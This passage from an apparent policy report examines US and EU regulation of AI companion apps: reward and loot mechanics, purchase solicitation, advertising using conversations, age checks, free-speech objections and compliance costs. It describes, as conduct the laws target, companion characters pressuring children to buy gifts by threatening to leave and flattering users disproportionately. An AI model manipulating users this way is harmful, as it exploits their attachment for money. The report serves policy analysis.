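Other states have gone further. Tobey and colleagues found that ten of the twelve laws they compared have stricter rules for minors, which generally include measures against manipulative engagement tactics, such as offering points or rewards. Most of these rules apply only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor.

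A ban on rewards would make it harder for an app to build daily habits with free coins. But it could increase coin sales, because users who can no longer earn coins must buy them or go without. The obvious substitute for a random draw is the same card at a fixed price. The app would still earn money from users' attachment, but users would know what the card costs.

The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban paid random draws in games directed at minors and let adults switch them off. If the same rules covered companion apps, Linky would have to change its card draws, but Replika could keep selling clothes at fixed prices.

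### Purchases and prices

None of the American companion laws described here caps what an adult can spend or requires an app to show gem prices in dollars. Adam's Law does bar a character from soliciting gifts, in-app purchases or other spending from a child by presenting them as necessary to maintain the relationship.

This rule applies directly to the sale of virtual goods. It would cover a character that threatens to leave unless the child buys it a ring, but probably not one that merely admires a coat in the shop. The Assembly committee's summary of the June version listed soliciting gifts and purchases without that qualification, so legislators may have narrowed the rule before passing it. A company could also move the request from the character to an ordinary shop screen or, as Enjoy does, make closeness depend on a level that gifts raise. Courts would have to decide whether such a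 level counts as the chatbot soliciting a purchase.

Families can sue for financial harm only if it exceeds $1,000 per child. A child who bought 25 of Enjoy's $39.90 packs would spend $997.50, just under the threshold. Public prosecutors don't face this threshold and can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

Adults can lose much more. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, mentions a married man who spent $10,000 in an app on a virtual girlfriend before his wife found out. Neither Adam's Law nor New York's second law would have limited his spending once the company had established that he was an adult.

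A rule requiring prices to be shown in real money, as the EU proposes for games, would mostly affect apps that sell gifts or messages for virtual currency. If those companies earn less once users can see the cost, they could switch to subscriptions, which are already priced in dollars or euros. A spending cap would have a similar effect and would also give companies a reason to find more buyers, since they would earn less from each high spender.

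### Advertising and the use of conversations

Adam's Law allows companies to advertise to children but restricts how they choose the advertisements. A company may not target a child using personal information from a conversation, or track the child across other companies' services to select advertisements. It may use the child's age, approximate location and device, and any interest in goods or services the child has expressed during the session. It must label every advertisement and may not sell the child's data.

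If a 15-year-old says she wants running shoes, the app may show her an ad for them, but if she says she feels ugly, the company can't use that to sell her make-up. The law therefore still allows plain display advertising but removes much of the extra income a company could earn from what a child confides. The committee's June summary described a broader ban on product advertising during chats.

For adults, Figueroa proposes a stricter separation between companionship and commerce that would prohibit undisclosed promotion in conversations where users reasonably believe they are talking to a companion and not a seller. He argues that the harm from one such recommendation may seem trivial, but that at scale the practice changes what people can expect from a conversation. His proposal would allow a banner beside the chat, and would apply even when the user already pays for the app.

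Advertisers have begun to build the systems that such a rule would affect. Rijo reports that Kontext, which places advertisements in AI applications, raised $10 million in 2025. But he also cites a forecast that more than 80% of American AI advertising in 2026 would appear next to AI content instead of inside chat interfaces. A ban on hidden promotion would therefore cost companies little at present.

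A complete advertising ban, which Replika's founder wants, would cost much more. In the first nine months of 2025, Talkie and Xingye earned $11.2 million from advertisers and $7.6 million from users. To replace the advertising revenue, the apps would have needed either about $13.50 instead of about $5.50 from each of their 1.39 million paying users, or two and a half times as many paying users.

MiniMax could close part of that gap by limiting free chat, which would also reduce its computing bill. Or it might sell more subscriptions, charge for messages or encourage larger gifts. A ban would help users if the company replaced the lost revenue with a modest subscription, but it could leave some worse off if the money came from a few attached users who spend heavily.

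### Keeping minors out

Companies can avoid most of Adam's Law by excluding children. They then only have to determine users' ages and publish a description of how they do it. A company that admits children must either determine every user's age or give everyone the children's protections. A company that sells romance can't realistically choose the second option, because it would have to remove the romance for adults too.

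Apps will get much of the age information from phones and computers. Under another California law, the operating system asks for the user's age when someone sets up a device, then sends each app an age bracket. For browsers, where that signal may be missing, proposed state regulations would allow methods such as facial age estimation or identity documents but would not let users simply declare that they are adults, according to Eichen and Leong.

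New York's second law forbids the listed features for anyone whose age the company has not checked. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't rely on government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards.

Current age ratings are unreliable. Rijo cites a Deepsee.io study in which store ratings left 60% of 4,346 companion apps open to minors. Of 306 apps available in both major stores, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ on Apple's App Store.

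Connecticut's law, which takes effect in 2027, prohibits companies from offering a companion to minors if they could reasonably foresee that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a similar test because he feared the bill could amount to a total ban for minors. China's interim measures prohibit virtual partners and other virtual intimate relationships for minors.

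US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, the bill would ban AI companions for minors nationwide and require companies to verify users' ages. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Excluding minors loses an advertising-funded app more revenue than an app that relies on payments, because teenagers can watch advertisements without a payment card. Age checks may also drive away adults. If three in ten new users leave when asked for proof of age, an advertising-funded app could lose about three-tenths of its revenue from new users. A subscription app would lose less if most of those who left would never have paid. Rules that exclude minors therefore push companies to seek adult subscribers and sell them romantic or sexual features, because the age check that allows these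 features is already in place.

### Objections and replies

Rules for minors also affect adults, who may face age checks to use features restricted for minors (Popular AI, 2026, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*). Someone who discusses an illness or an affair with a companion may not want to give the same company a scan of their face. Popular AI also points out that nobody knows exactly where encouragement becomes flattery.

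New York's requirement to delete age data addresses part of the privacy objection to age checks, and an age signal from the user's phone reveals less than an identity document does. But the objection remains reasonable for people who use a browser. The organisation Oakland Privacy instead asked legislators considering Adam's Law to protect users of all ages, which would reduce the need for age checks but restrict adults' choices. Real-money prices and optional limits interfere much less with adults, because people who like the app can keep using it as before.

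Free speech is a more serious legal problem in the United States. The American Innovators Network, a startup industry group, argued that the ban on excessive sycophancy in an earlier draft of Adam's Law was too vague and might violate the First Amendment. The final version refers instead to praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is clearer but still requires judgement.

The Assembly committee's staff replied that a language model generates words that no person chose in advance, so its replies may not be anyone's protected expression. They cited a concurrence in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that protection could weaken as an AI system becomes more independent of human choices. In a Florida case over a teenager's suicide, a judge denied Character.AI's request to dismiss the claims on free-speech grounds. The parties settled, so no higher court has ruled on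 the point.

The staff also quote legal scholars who think free speech protection might apply when a small group carefully shapes a model to express its own views. The writer of a Character.AI character could make a similar argument. Rules on prices, purchases and the use of data are probably safer from legal challenge, because American courts protect commercial speech less strongly and these rules leave most of the conversation unregulated.

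The federal government could also challenge the state laws. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on First Amendment grounds. The order alone doesn't invalidate any state law.

Small companies complain about the cost of compliance. The American Innovators Network objected to annual risk assessments and independent audits, and TechNet, another industry group, argued that audits might not make products safer than good internal testing. The final version of Adam's Law makes concessions to both. A company must assess risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and can use one assessment for several comparable ones. Until 2032, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need audits.

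That threshold excludes most companion companies. Character.AI was earning about $64 million a year, and Chai reports $120 million. Kunlun Tech, which owns Linky, appears to earn more than $500 million, but the company that operates the app may be a smaller subsidiary. The companies that depend most on users' attachment will face the least independent scrutiny, because the audits will mainly apply to large companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, for which companionship is a small part of the business.

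Penalties could still ruin a small developer. Seewa AI was earning about $100 a month, so the maximum penalty for one negligent violation affecting one child would exceed four years of its revenue. If Seewa AI couldn't afford to protect children, its cheapest legal option would be to exclude them.

The Business Council, a New York business group, argues in its statement *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the state's definitions are so broad that the law would in effect ban minors from useful educational and research tools. TechNet made a related point about California, where a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork could face the same two-hour limit as one talking to a virtual boyfriend. A parent can raise the limit, but only after linking an account. A rule based on how an app earns money might distinguish companion apps from general assistants better than a definition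 based on what a chatbot can do, though general assistants can also sell subscriptions and advertisements.

Users may also move to less careful apps. Several independent developers told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that they had recruited users from Character.AI after it restricted minors. But Character.AI acted alone, whereas a state law applies to every company that offers a companion there. A small foreign website could still gain users by ignoring the law, because it is much harder to punish than Meta. Belgium's largely ignored ban on loot boxes shows how much enforcement matters. App stores could help by refusing apps that ignore age signals, though users could still reach companions through websites.

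### Compliance and effects so far

There is little evidence yet on whether any of these laws reduces dependency. TechNet told California's legislators in 2026 that no empirical record existed for judging SB 243. Companies' first annual reports under that law are due from July 2027, and must cover crisis referrals and suicide protocols, but not hours of use, spending or attempts to quit.

Companies have made changes mostly under pressure from lawsuits and legislators. OpenAI introduced parental controls after Adam Raine's parents sued it, and Meta announced daily time limits for teenagers' conversations with its AI characters. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243, while also facing several lawsuits. The law required AI disclosures, a suicide protocol, break reminders and limits on sexual content, but it didn't forbid open-ended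 chat with minors, so it can't fully explain the ban.

OpenAI supported Adam's Law, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The company may believe the law will make its product safer. It can also absorb the cost more easily than a company whose main product is an AI companion.

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent a letter to 13 companies, including Chai, Nomi and the maker of Replika. The attorneys general asked the companies to separate "revenue optimization" from decisions about model safety, and to judge staff partly on safety instead of only on growth or revenue. This would address the incentive more directly than a break reminder does, because the people who decide how a model replies would no longer be responsible for its revenue. But the letter only requested these changes, and Adam's Law does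 not require them.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, develop characters and test for harm. It used a power that lets it compel answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Concern about chatbots also prompted investigations in Congress that year, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

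Those answers could show whether a company has measured the revenue from longer conversations or from users who struggled to leave, which outsiders can only estimate. But the FTC didn't send orders to the makers of Replika, Talkie, Tipsy Chat or Linky, so the inquiry will reveal much less about companion apps that depend on revenue from messages, gifts or random draws.
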